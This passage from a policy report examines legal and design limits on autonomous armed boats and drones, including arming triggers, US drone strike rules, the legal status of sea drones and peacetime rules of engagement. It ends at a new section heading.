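A government can also get around an armed-conflict trigger by describing police work as war. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels, after American forces had begun to sink boats suspected of smuggling. Many legal scholars rejected the claim because smuggling is a crime and the cartels were not engaged in protracted fighting with the United States. If the administration's own lawyers had decided whether an armed conflict existed, the trigger would have been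 met.

### An undeclared blockade

Suppose a rival's coastguard starts turning back merchant ships bound for an island's main port and calls this a customs inspection. Neither side has declared war or opened fire, and whether an armed conflict exists is debatable. Blockade is traditionally an act of war, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of another state's coasts, but the rival denies that it is blockading anything. In 1962 the United States likewise called its blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" to avoid the implication that it was an act of war.

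With a trigger based on a declaration or a first attack, the island's boats still need human orders. This is the right result because a blockade unfolds over days, the radio links probably still work, and the port is full of civilian ships. The legal trigger is risky here because the island's lawyers could conclude that an armed conflict had begun and release the boats while diplomats were still negotiating. A leader could make the same mistake, but would have to do so openly.

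The mine rules would also constrain outside powers. The Belfer Center expects American policymakers to allow advanced smart mines in a blockade of Taiwan. Before an armed conflict began, the American handbook would require mines in international waters to be controllable, unless the United States invoked the narrow self-defence exception.

### A surprise first salvo

Now suppose the rival opens with missiles. A subsonic sea-skimming missile may appear over a ship's horizon only 25 kilometres away and arrive about a minute and a half later. No leader can assess the attack and send an order in that time. A first-attack trigger could act fast enough, but only if the navy trusts its sensors to distinguish a real salvo from a false one, the judgement that failed in the Gulf of Tonkin.

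If fire at incoming missiles is exempt, the trigger applies only to attacks on vessels, and a leader has more time to decide about those. The drawback is that uncrewed boats cannot launch a counter-attack by themselves in the opening minutes, although crewed ships and any boat with a working link can still do so on a commander's order. This limit matters more when uncrewed boats carry more of the fleet's firepower, so a drawback that is minor for a navy today may become serious as it buys more of them.

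### A boat that never gets the order

Lost contact is the hardest case for any trigger. Suppose a boat loses its link at 02:00 and the leader authorises autonomous fire at 02:10. The boat never receives the order, so it cannot fire on its own even though war has begun, and the enemy may sink it without a fight. A rival that knows about the rule has a reason to jam first, because jamming would keep the boats from firing.

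Treating loss of contact alone as a trigger would be much worse. Antennas fail and navies jam each other in peacetime, so an ordinary fault in a tense month could free the boat to fire. A narrower rule would let it fire only if it had lost contact and had also been damaged by weapons fire. Firing by mistake would then require two unlikely failures at once, but a single accident could cause both. For example, a collision with a militia vessel could break the antenna and look like a hit.

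A boat that receives permission to fire and then loses contact may also miss the order to stop, and keep attacking ships after a ceasefire.

### Ways to build the switch

Three designs deal with different parts of this problem. In a default-off design, the weapon cannot fire at a vessel by itself until it receives an arming order, as with a controllable mine. A lost signal leaves the weapon safe, so this design gives the best protection against an accidental start, but it fails in the way the 02:10 example describes. The order must carry a code that the enemy cannot forge. Navies switch some mines on and off with coded sound signals through the water, and adding this channel to radio makes jamming harder, although sound has a limited range.

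Authority to fire can be set to lapse unless someone renews it. The one-hour rule for unanchored mines works this way, as did the mines that the US Navy laid off the coast of North Vietnam in 1972. According to War on the Rocks, most of those mines had already become harmless when American forces came to clear them the following year. An American landmine policy of 2020 set self-destruct times of at most 30 days, some as short as two hours.

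It is hard to choose how long each grant of authority should last. If it lasts 12 hours, a boat out of contact can go on fighting for up to 12 hours after a ceasefire, and it cannot attack ships for the remaining 60 hours of a three-day patrol. Expiry also gives a government a reason to issue permission early, during the crisis, so that the boats already hold it if the communication links fail. The authority would then no longer begin with hostilities.

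Two-person authorisation requires two officials to approve the arming order separately, as the United States does for access to nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that each official can be reached in time with a probability of 90% and would wrongly approve an order 1% of the time:

| Who must approve | Chance of reaching enough officials | Chance of a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 1 in 100 |
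| Both of two officials | 81% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of five officials | 99.95% | about 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the navy reaches everyone and that the officials make their mistakes independently. In a real crisis they would probably look at the same radar picture, and if it is false, the second signature adds little protection. The rule is better at stopping one reckless officer, or an intruder who has stolen one set of codes. Giving the second official a separate source of information, such as a different country's radar, would help more than adding a third signature.

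A navy can use all three designs together. Its boats would leave port with autonomous fire at vessels switched off. Any two of five officials could switch it on after a confirmed attack, and the permission would lapse after 12 hours. A boat already out of contact when the war began would never fire at a ship, so the navy would have to plan its opening defence without that boat.

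## What US drone strike rules show about geographic limits

For more than a decade, American presidents have set special rules for killing suspected terrorists outside recognised war zones. People ordered these strikes, mostly with remotely piloted drones, so the rules are not a direct test of limits on autonomous weapons. They are still relevant because they have long made permission to kill depend on location. Under the 2013 rules, the United States could use the same drone with fewer restrictions in Iraq than in Yemen.

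### The 2013 guidance

President Barack Obama announced the rules in a speech in May 2013. The government released the document itself, the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), in redacted form in August 2016, during a lawsuit. The procedures covered strikes and capture raids against terrorist targets outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities".

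A target could be a known individual or a thing, such as a vehicle bomb or an explosives store. Either had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat to U.S. persons", and officials could not propose a killing as a punishment or a substitute for a trial. Before a strike they needed:

- near certainty that the target was present;
- near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants;
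- an assessment that capture was not feasible;
- an assessment that the local authorities could not or would not deal with the threat;
- an assessment that no other reasonable alternative existed.

The standard for non-combatants was much stricter than the law of war, which forbids only excessive civilian harm. The published text does not define "near certainty" numerically.

Approval came in two stages. An agency first submitted a plan that set out its objectives, its legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long its authority would last. Lawyers and senior national security officials reviewed the plan, and the president decided whether to approve it. The agency then nominated individuals. Intelligence analysts assessed each nomination, lawyers checked it, and the deputy heads of the main security departments considered it. If all the department heads agreed, the head of the agency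 could approve the killing after notifying the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

The guidance had several exceptions. An agency could ask the president to vary the rules for a fleeting opportunity, and the president could approve any lawful strike outside them. The rules did not cover the urgent defence of American or partner forces, and they did not bind the CIA in Pakistan. Zenko, in *Obama’s Drone Strikes Reforms Don’t Apply to 46 Percent*, estimated that 44 of the 96 drone strikes in the two years after the announcement were in Pakistan.

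### Relabelling a place

The largest exception was for areas of active hostilities, where none of these standards applied. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016), officials decided which places qualified by considering whether an armed conflict existed in law, the terrorist threat, the intensity of American operations and the need to protect American forces. Counting American operations makes the test partly circular, because the United States could help a place qualify by carrying out more strikes there.

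In the summer of 2016, Libya's prime minister asked for help in driving the Islamic State out of the city of Sirte. The Obama administration labelled Sirte an area of active hostilities, and by late November American forces had carried out 420 airstrikes there. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* concluded that a president could easily lift the limits on strikes, and that they would not bind the next president.

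President Donald Trump relabelled three provinces of Yemen in late January 2017, days after taking office. Officials cited by Just Security said he approved the change at the same dinner where he approved a commando raid on a Yemeni village. The raid killed nine children under 13, according to Serle and Purkiss (2017) of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked American strikes. Martinez (2017) reported in *US military now authorized to conduct offensive airstrikes in Somalia* that American forces had carried out 45 strikes in Yemen by the end of March, more than in any previous full year.

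On 29 March, Trump approved the same label for southern Somalia, for 180 days. Commanders in such areas needed only "reasonable certainty" that they would not harm civilians, but General Thomas Waldhauser, who led American forces in Africa, said he would keep the near-certainty standard. Serle and Purkiss found no increase in strikes in Somalia until July, although the total for the year doubled.

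Strikes in Yemen tripled in 2017, to 125. The label probably made this easier, but a president who wanted a more aggressive campaign might have found a way to order one under the old rules. The delay in Somalia shows that commanders with permission to strike don't always use it immediately.

### New presidents, new rules

Later in 2017, Trump replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). These rules applied everywhere abroad, regardless of the label. Individual targets did not have to pose an imminent threat if they belonged to a group that posed one or was fighting the United States. The rules still required near certainty that non-combatants would not be harmed, but an agency could propose a variation from that standard.

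President Joe Biden restored the geographic line in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, only the president could label an area, and only in writing. Kokotakis (2023), in *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*, notes that the stricter rules covered every country except Iraq and Syria.

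Just Security's *What the White House Use of Force Policy Means* nevertheless predicted little change in Somalia. One likely reason is that Biden's memorandum exempted the defence of foreign partners under attack. Before 2017, American forces had justified their airstrikes against al-Shabaab, the main Somali insurgent group, as defence of Somali and African Union troops.

Trump revoked Biden's rules on 30 January 2025 and restored his own from 2017, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The following month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets, as CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported.

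| Rules | Where they applied | Who approved the killing of a named person |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Outside areas of active hostilities | The agency head if all department heads agreed, otherwise the president |
| 2017, restored in 2025 | Everywhere abroad | Whoever had that power under an approved campaign plan |
| 2022 | Outside areas of active hostilities | The president |

### What the casualty figures can show

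The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published the official count in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). It reports 473 strikes between January 2009 and the end of 2015, and 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. That is 0.14 to 0.25 non-combatant deaths per strike by the official figures, and roughly 0.4 to 1.9 by the others.

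ODNI offered three explanations. The government might have secret evidence that some people outsiders counted as civilians were fighters. Its analysts could also use drone video and intercepted communications from before and after a strike. And terrorist groups planted false reports in local media, which some outside estimates relied on. All three explanations may be true, but outsiders can't check the secret evidence. If analysts mistook someone for a fighter before a strike, they might repeat the mistake when they counted the dead.

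The official total combines the years before and after the 2013 rules, so it cannot show whether they worked. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) lists 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. American forces had carried out 420 strikes in Sirte alone, so this count must leave out most or all of that campaign. Relabelling a place therefore also removed deaths there from the statistics. In 2019 Trump ended the requirement to publish the annual summary, according to Fortune (2019).

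Independent data on Pakistan look more encouraging. Bennett-Jones reports that 371 strikes before Obama's speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians, while the next 42 killed at most six. But the guidance did not apply to CIA strikes in Pakistan, so these figures are poor evidence that it worked.

Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, concluded from interviews with officials that the Obama administration had begun to apply the near-certainty standard about two years before announcing it. They looked for a sudden change in civilian deaths in Pakistan at that earlier date and estimated a fall of 12 deaths a month, or about two per strike. This estimate isolates the standard's effect only if nothing else important changed at the same time, and much else changed in 2011. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May, and in November American aircraft killed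 24 Pakistani soldiers, after which the drone strikes paused for weeks.

CNA (2014), a research organisation that works for the US military, found that operations in Pakistan and Yemen were not fully meeting the guidance's two aims of successful missions and fewer civilian casualties. Stricter standards plausibly saved civilian lives, but there is much less evidence that geographic limits did, because the best-documented fall in deaths happened where the written rules did not apply.

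### The drug boats

Since September 2025, American forces have attacked boats that they accuse of carrying drugs through the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By 1 December 2026, they had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). Previously, the US Coast Guard usually stopped such boats and arrested their crews.

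The Trump administration first designated several cartels as terrorist organisations. It then argued that their drugs killed so many Americans that the trade amounted to an armed attack, and that the United States could therefore defend itself. In October 2025 it told Congress that this was an armed conflict and called the smugglers unlawful combatants. On that view, American forces could kill them even when they threatened nobody. Government lawyers reportedly also treated the drugs as a lawful target because their sale would fund the cartels' violence. The Obama administration had used similar reasoning to justify bombing the Islamic State's oil and cash.

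Many of the legal scholars who found no armed conflict, because there was no protracted fighting, also reject the other steps. They argue that selling drugs is not an armed attack, even if many buyers die, and that a terrorist designation lets the government freeze assets and prosecute supporters but not kill them. Without an armed conflict, the crews are criminal suspects, and the stricter rules for policing apply. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People*, therefore counts the dead as civilians.

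The critics have the stronger case, because if deaths from a smuggled product counted as an armed attack, almost any government could declare war on its traffickers. The White House report for 2025 defends the strikes by citing self-defence and the president's constitutional powers, and does not repeat the claim that there is an armed conflict.

Even a near-certainty standard might not have protected the crews. The 2013 guidance did not count people as non-combatants if the United States could target them in national self-defence. Under that definition, a government that claims self-defence against everyone on a boat can sink it with near certainty that no non-combatants will be harmed.

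The administration also claimed wartime authority for the strikes while denying that the domestic limits on going to war applied. In November 2025, a senior Justice Department lawyer told Congress that the strikes were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that generally requires presidents to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The administration argued that drones largely carried out the strikes and that the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel. A state with uncrewed weapons could use the same argument to claim wartime authority to fire while avoiding its own domestic limits. A rule that allows autonomous fire only during hostilities would need to close this gap, for example by requiring the government to first accept that those limits apply.

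### What carries over to autonomous weapons

An armed boat in a disputed strait could check its position against a map more reliably than a tired officer could. But a government draws the map and can redraw it quickly and informally. Two features of the drone rules would make this harder and are easy to copy: Biden's requirement for a written order from the president, and the 180-day expiry date for Somalia. If the government also had to publish each change, other states would at least know that the rules had loosened.

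Looser rules would take effect faster with autonomous weapons than with human commanders. Waldhauser was able to keep the stricter standard after Trump relabelled southern Somalia, but a flotilla of autonomous boats would apply a new map as soon as the boats received it. They would apply a tighter rule just as quickly, provided they still had a working link.

Most of the 2013 approval process would not work for the boat. Analysts could study a suspect for weeks, but the boat's operator has three minutes and does not know who is on the approaching vessel. Officials could still approve an area, a period and a type of target in advance, as they did in the first stage of the 2013 process. Engineers would also have to express "near certainty" as a number. If they chose 99%, and every strike only just met that standard, about five of the 473 strikes in the official count would have gone wrong.

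The drone rules also exempted urgent self-defence, which is the usual reason for a patrol boat to fire in peacetime, so they provide little evidence about how a geographic limit would work in a close encounter at sea.

No rival relied on these limits either. The United States adopted them on its own, kept parts of them secret and could revoke them at any time. They were meant to protect civilians and America's reputation, and al-Shabaab did not restrain its own forces in return. A limit meant to prevent an accidental war must also influence the rival navy, whose captains have to decide whether an approaching armed boat might fire by itself. Those captains could not rely on a limit whose full text was secret, as the 2013 guidance's was for more than three years.

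## Legal status and self-defence of uncrewed military vehicles in peacetime

A captain who meets an armed uncrewed boat has to decide whether it might fire and what action against it would be lawful. Foreign sailors may not board a warship without permission, and an attack on one can give its state a right to use force in reply. Diplomats wrote the relevant treaties with crews in mind, so it is unclear how far either rule protects an uncrewed boat.

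### Ship, warship or weapon

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets four conditions for a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be commanded by an officer with a government commission, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

The dispute over whether a drone can be a warship is mostly about the officer and the crew, since a navy can easily paint marks on a drone. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook on naval law allows them to command and operate a warship remotely. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), the chief of naval operations can legally designate an American uncrewed vessel as a warship.

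*From technology to law*, an article on the status of sea drones, rejects this reading because it takes "manned" to mean that people are on board. On that view, a boat that sailors steer from land is not a warship. The article does accept that an officer ashore can command a ship, since the word "command" doesn't require the officer to be aboard. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, doubts that drones are even ships, because Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) leaves open whether they are ships but calls warship status unlikely either way.

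The crew requirement goes back to the 1856 ban on privateering, in which governments licensed private owners to capture enemy ships. States wanted whoever fought at sea to answer to a government. Naval personnel at a console do so just as much as sailors on deck, so the American reading serves the purpose of the rule, although it stretches the meaning of "manned". That reading becomes less convincing as the boat operates with less human control. Software cannot hold an officer's commission, and *From technology to law* concludes that a fully autonomous boat also fails the command condition. The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, a guide to naval warfare from the US Naval War College, nevertheless allows for autonomous warships.

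There is too little state practice to settle the legal status of uncrewed vessels. Australia classes remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine calls its explosive boats drones or weapons and does not appear to have registered them as ships. The Newport Manual also treats expendable, explosive-laden boats as weapons, although Article 29 has no exception for expendable ships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary on the website of the Chinese think tank SCSPI, accuses the United States of defining naval terms to its own advantage. However, China also builds armed uncrewed boats and may come to find the American definition useful. The Lowy Institute compares the dispute to an older one about submarines, which ended because so many navies wanted them. It says Southeast Asian states with few uncrewed vessels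 may contest the legality of other countries' boats.

### Uncrewed aircraft

Aircraft fit into existing law more easily. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, an aircraft is a state aircraft if a military, customs or police service uses it, whether or not anyone is aboard. A state aircraft needs permission to fly over another country's territory, and aircraft have no equivalent of a ship's right of innocent passage through the territorial sea.

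The U.S. Marine Corps handbook treats every drone that the Defense Department operates as a military aircraft. Its definition of a military aircraft requires a crew under military discipline, but that crew may have "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" the aircraft. The word "preprogrammed" could cover a drone that makes its own decisions after launch. The definition of a warship in the law of the sea has no equivalent word.

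### What follows from the status

Immunity depends on status less than one might expect. On the American view, any vessel or aircraft that a state uses for non-commercial government work is immune from foreign search and seizure, with or without a crew. *From technology to law* accepts that a drone that is not a warship might still have immunity because of the work it does. The differences are larger for passage and for the use of force:

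| Status of the boat | Immunity from search and seizure | Passage through a foreign territorial sea | Legal effect of an attack on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Innocent passage | May count as an armed attack on its state |
| Other government ship | Yes | Innocent passage | Less clear |
| Weapon | Disputed | No right of its own | May be unlawful force, but not by itself an armed attack |

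An armed uncrewed boat would have the right to cross a disputed strait used for international navigation, even if the bordering states object, only if it counts as a ship. If it counts as a weapon, entering another state's territorial sea could violate that state's sovereignty. A navy could carry the boat through on a larger ship, but launching a military device in a foreign territorial sea makes the larger ship's passage non-innocent. An underwater vehicle on innocent passage must surface and show its flag. Weapon status might also bring new duties. *From technology to law* proposes that a sea drone should disable itself within an hour of losing contact with its operators, by analogy with the 1907 rule for drifting mines.

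Foreign officials need the commanding officer's permission to board a warship, but an uncrewed warship has nobody aboard to give or refuse it. If its link has failed, nobody can answer by radio either. Under the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, a warship may board a vessel without nationality in international waters. A vessel may be treated as having no nationality if it displays no name or flag, or if the person in charge makes no claim of nationality when asked. An unmarked drone with a broken antenna could meet both conditions. Its owner could still claim immunity afterwards, but the foreign navy would already have had time to copy its data.

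### Four incidents

On 15 December 2016, Chinese sailors took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. The crew of its mother ship, the USNS *Bowditch*, had been about to recover it. The United States called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China's defence ministry said the sailors had found an unidentified device and removed it to protect passing ships. China returned the glider five days later.

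The United States had a strong claim that the glider was "sovereign immune", because it was government property doing government work, but a weak claim that it was a "vessel". Lawfare notes that legal definitions of a ship can be broad enough to include a bathtub and still exclude "a mere glider or float". China avoided both questions by saying that it had not known what the device was. According to the Pentagon, the *Bowditch*'s crew had radioed to ask for the glider back, which makes China's explanation hard to believe.

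On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said that the drone was in international airspace, 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. Iran said that the drone had entered Iranian airspace and ignored radio warnings, and told the UN Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Iran had no right to fire if the drone was in international airspace. If the drone had entered Iranian airspace, Iran's sovereignty over that airspace gave it a better argument than Article 51, because an unarmed drone on a surveillance flight is not carrying out an armed attack. An Iranian commander added that his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American patrol plane nearby, with 35 people on board, although they could have done so.

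In late August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship in the Persian Gulf began towing away an American sail drone, a small wind-powered boat with cameras and sensors. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranians let the drone go after about four hours. Days later, an Iranian warship took two more from the Red Sea and gave them back the next day, without their cameras, according to American officials. Iran said the drones had endangered shipping, which might justify moving a drifting boat out of a traffic lane but cannot justify keeping the cameras. The US Navy described the first drone as government property, so it did not need to argue that the drone was a vessel.

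On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The United States said that the fighters dumped fuel on the drone in international airspace and that one then hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said that the drone was flying with its transponder off, entered an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and lost control in a sharp manoeuvre. American video showed a fighter spraying fuel as it passed, and then a bent propeller blade. Russia may have warned pilots of danger by declaring the area closed, but the declaration did not make international airspace Russian.

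None of these vehicles fired, and the United States did not respond to any of the incidents with an armed strike. People discussing such cases often confuse three claims about self-defence: that a state may use force to protect its vehicle, that a crew may protect itself against a vehicle, and that a vehicle may fire to protect itself.

### Force to protect a vehicle

Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from "a mere frontier incident" by its scale and effects, as the legal scholar Lott recounts. Under that test, the loss of one small drone would rarely count as an armed attack. The United States rejects the test and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, according to the Lieber Institute. In 2003 the court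 said it could not rule out that mining a single military vessel might be enough to justify self-defence, so it matters a great deal whether a drone counts as a military vessel.

The best argument for a right to defend uncrewed vehicles is that, without it, a rival could clear a strait of uncrewed patrols one boat at a time, with each loss too small to justify a response. A state that replaced its crewed patrols with drones would then lose legal protection for its presence there.

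However, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Once the drone has been destroyed, force cannot save it, so a later strike must be necessary to prevent further attacks. Proportionality depends on how much force is needed to prevent them, and the price of the drone is a poor guide to that. In 2019 President Trump approved strikes on Iran and called them off shortly before they were due. He said a general had told him to expect about 150 deaths, and that this would not be proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone.

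A state can more easily justify protecting an uncrewed vehicle while a seizure is still going on. The American patrol ship and helicopter in the Persian Gulf got the sail drone back without firing. If the Iranians had refused to release it, the Americans could have kept following the tow, demanded compensation or sent escorts with the next drone. A state probably has a right to defend an uncrewed vehicle in some circumstances, but with options like these, it would seldom need to kill anyone.

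### Force to protect a crew

The case for letting crews defend themselves is much stronger. In July 2019, a month after the RQ-4 was lost, the crew of the USS *Boxer* took what Trump called defensive action against an Iranian drone that had come within about 1,000 yards and ignored calls to stand down. He said the crew had destroyed it, but Iran denied losing a drone.

Most rules of engagement contain a right of "unit self-defence" against hostile acts and hostile intent. In *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), Henderson and Cavanagh, two Australian air force officers, argue that this right consists of three things and is not a separate legal right. The first is a share of the state's right of self-defence, which the state delegates to a commander. The second is each person's ordinary right under criminal law to protect themselves and others. The third is an order to use force when certain triggers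 are present. When a drone threatens a ship's crew, all three may apply. Mistakenly shooting at an uncrewed vehicle is also much less serious than mistakenly shooting at a crewed one, because it kills nobody aboard.

Drone boats can be a serious threat, and few captains would now let an unknown one come alongside. *From technology to law* lists three Russian warships that Ukraine reportedly sank with Magura V5 sea drones in 2024. By 2025, boats of the Magura family had reportedly shot down a helicopter and a fighter jet.

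Shooting at a drone can be unnecessary even if a mistake would do little harm. Many drones that approach a warship are there to film it, and the crew can often turn away, jam the drone's radio link or fire a warning shot. A warning works only if the drone's operator or software can understand it, which is one reason navies need agreed rules for these encounters and for judging hostile intent. Crews who get used to shooting at drones may also become too quick to decide that an approaching vessel is uncrewed.

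### A vehicle that fires to save itself

Under American standing rules of engagement, the pilot of a crewed aircraft might be allowed to destroy an enemy's fire-control radar, which guides missiles to their targets, if it locks on to the aircraft. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, Herb Lin (2016) asked whether the operator of an armed drone had the same authority if the radar locked on to the drone, but said he had no opinion on the correct answer.

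Henderson and Cavanagh's analysis suggests that the criminal-law right of self-defence does not apply to a drone, because it has nobody aboard to protect. Any force used to protect the drone must therefore rest on authority delegated by the state, and the state cannot delegate a wider right than it has. If the state itself may not kill people merely to save a drone, its drone may not do so either. The wording of American doctrine might still allow such killing, because it has traditionally described unit self-defence as protecting a "force element", including its personnel, and an uncrewed boat could be a force element without personnel. The Defense Department's exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment also implies that some vessels will protect themselves.

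There are reasonable arguments for letting uncrewed boats defend themselves. A rival that captures an armed boat gains its weapons, codes and software. A boat that screens a crewed ship protects the people aboard that ship, and losing it could leave them open to attack. If every boat yields, hostile crews will learn that they can seize them, as Iranian crews did with three unarmed boats within a week.

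However, an uncrewed boat allows responses that a captain could not decently impose on a crew. It can wipe its memory, disable its weapons or sink itself, or its operators can accept the loss. Five coastguards who climb onto an empty boat to tow it away threaten nobody's life, so shooting them would fail the human rights test for using force in peacetime.

The armed boat's response should therefore depend on whether there are people aboard the attacker. If a missile or another uncrewed boat attacks it in the strait, the armed boat can shoot back without killing anyone, provided its software has identified the attacker correctly and no bystanders are in the way. If a crewed vessel approaches and no friendly people depend on the armed boat, it should hold its fire, even if it is captured or destroyed as a result. A navy unwilling to risk losing sensitive equipment this way could keep it off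 peacetime patrols.

### What wargames suggest about drone losses

Some experimental evidence supports the view that states tolerate the loss of machines. For *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven wargames with 28 participants who had military experience. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed MQ-1 drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

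All three teams that lost the crewed aircraft recommended airstrikes or other military attacks, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The four teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, threats, fighter escorts and shows of force, but none recommended a strike. Some participants joked about sending Katunia a bill, although several worried that ignoring the loss altogether would invite more attacks.

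Seven games are a small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose force were the same three that lost a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft had survived, so deaths explain only part of the difference.

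Real incidents suggest that states respond with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* finds similar restraint over drones in border incidents between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Syria.

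The experiment has several limits. The participants were Americans, and the Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) points out that Chinese or Russian officers might respond differently. None of the participants were elected politicians, who have to consider voters, and no opposing team answered their moves. The MQ-1 was an ageing aircraft that cost about $4 million, so the games are weak evidence of how people would react to losing a $130 million RQ-4, or to a tenth loss in a month.

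If nobody retaliates for lost drones, states have less reason to avoid shooting them down, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that players were more willing to do so. If drones are ten times as likely to be attacked as crewed aircraft, and each loss is a tenth as likely to escalate, the total risk of escalation is the same. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may also make governments more willing to use force. Baker (2025) adds in *Caught in the Undertow* that gaps in maritime law let states use uncrewed craft aggressively with few legal consequences, and that a state that misjudges its rival's patience could cause unexpected escalation.

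None of this evidence covers an armed boat that kills a foreign crew to save itself.

### Rules for shooting down drones

Several governments have made it easier to destroy uncrewed aircraft in their own airspace:

- In October 2022 Taiwan's defence minister said that Taiwan had widened its definition of a "first strike" because of Chinese drones, and would count any aircraft's incursion into its airspace as one.
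- In February 2023 Japan relaxed its rules so that its forces could fire on intruding balloons and drones to protect air traffic or people on the ground. Previously they could fire on an intruding aircraft only in self-defence or to avert an immediate danger.
- In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament allowed the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace, after two had flown in from Belarus that July. Romania had adopted a law on shooting down drones earlier in the year.
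- In 2025 the German cabinet backed a bill to let the armed forces shoot down dangerous drones as a last resort.

German constitutional law distinguishes unusually explicitly between aircraft with people on board and those without. In 2006 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because killing innocent passengers would violate their human dignity. It added that this objection did not apply to an aircraft with nobody on board.

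These rules are easier to defend than Russia's conduct over the Black Sea because they apply to each state's own airspace, where a foreign military drone has no right to be without permission. Applying them still takes judgement, as in September 2025, when Romanian pilots had a Russian drone in view but held their fire because of the risk to people below. The rules would work poorly at sea, where foreign ships may have a right of passage and it is harder to tell whether a vehicle is empty. A gunner can safely assume that a small quadcopter has no one aboard, but a 30-metre boat that usually sails without a crew may be carrying technicians.

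## Rules for peacetime encounters between uncrewed and crewed forces

Peacetime rules of engagement usually allow a captain to fire on an approaching boat only if it commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. The same conditions apply to fire from an uncrewed boat.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

American forces follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) unless they receive more specific orders. The rules define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. Force that directly impedes a unit's mission also counts, so ramming a patrol boat could qualify. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same targets. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so a commander may act before the last possible moment.

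Commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, according to *Weapons & Use of Force*, a chapter of a US Navy manual. If a senior authority has declared a force hostile, American units may attack it without waiting for either. In peacetime there is normally no such declaration, so the decision to use force depends on how the other vessel behaves.

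The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a handbook that any country can use to draft its own rules of engagement. The handbook's signs of hostile intent include aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing to within weapon range, using a targeting radar and ignoring warnings. None of these signs is conclusive, and forces have both missed real attacks and fired on boats that were not attacking. In October 2000, two men brought a small boat alongside the destroyer USS *Cole* in Aden harbour, made friendly gestures and set off a bomb that killed 17 sailors. In July 2012, guards on an American supply ship off Dubai fired on a fast-approaching boat and killed an Indian fisherman. The US Navy said the boat had ignored warnings, but the survivors said they had received none.

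Gaston (2017) describes similar errors on land. In Afghanistan, people died because they came too close to a checkpoint or ran away from international forces, both of which could look like a threat. Others died because they tended an irrigation ditch.

### What a machine could judge

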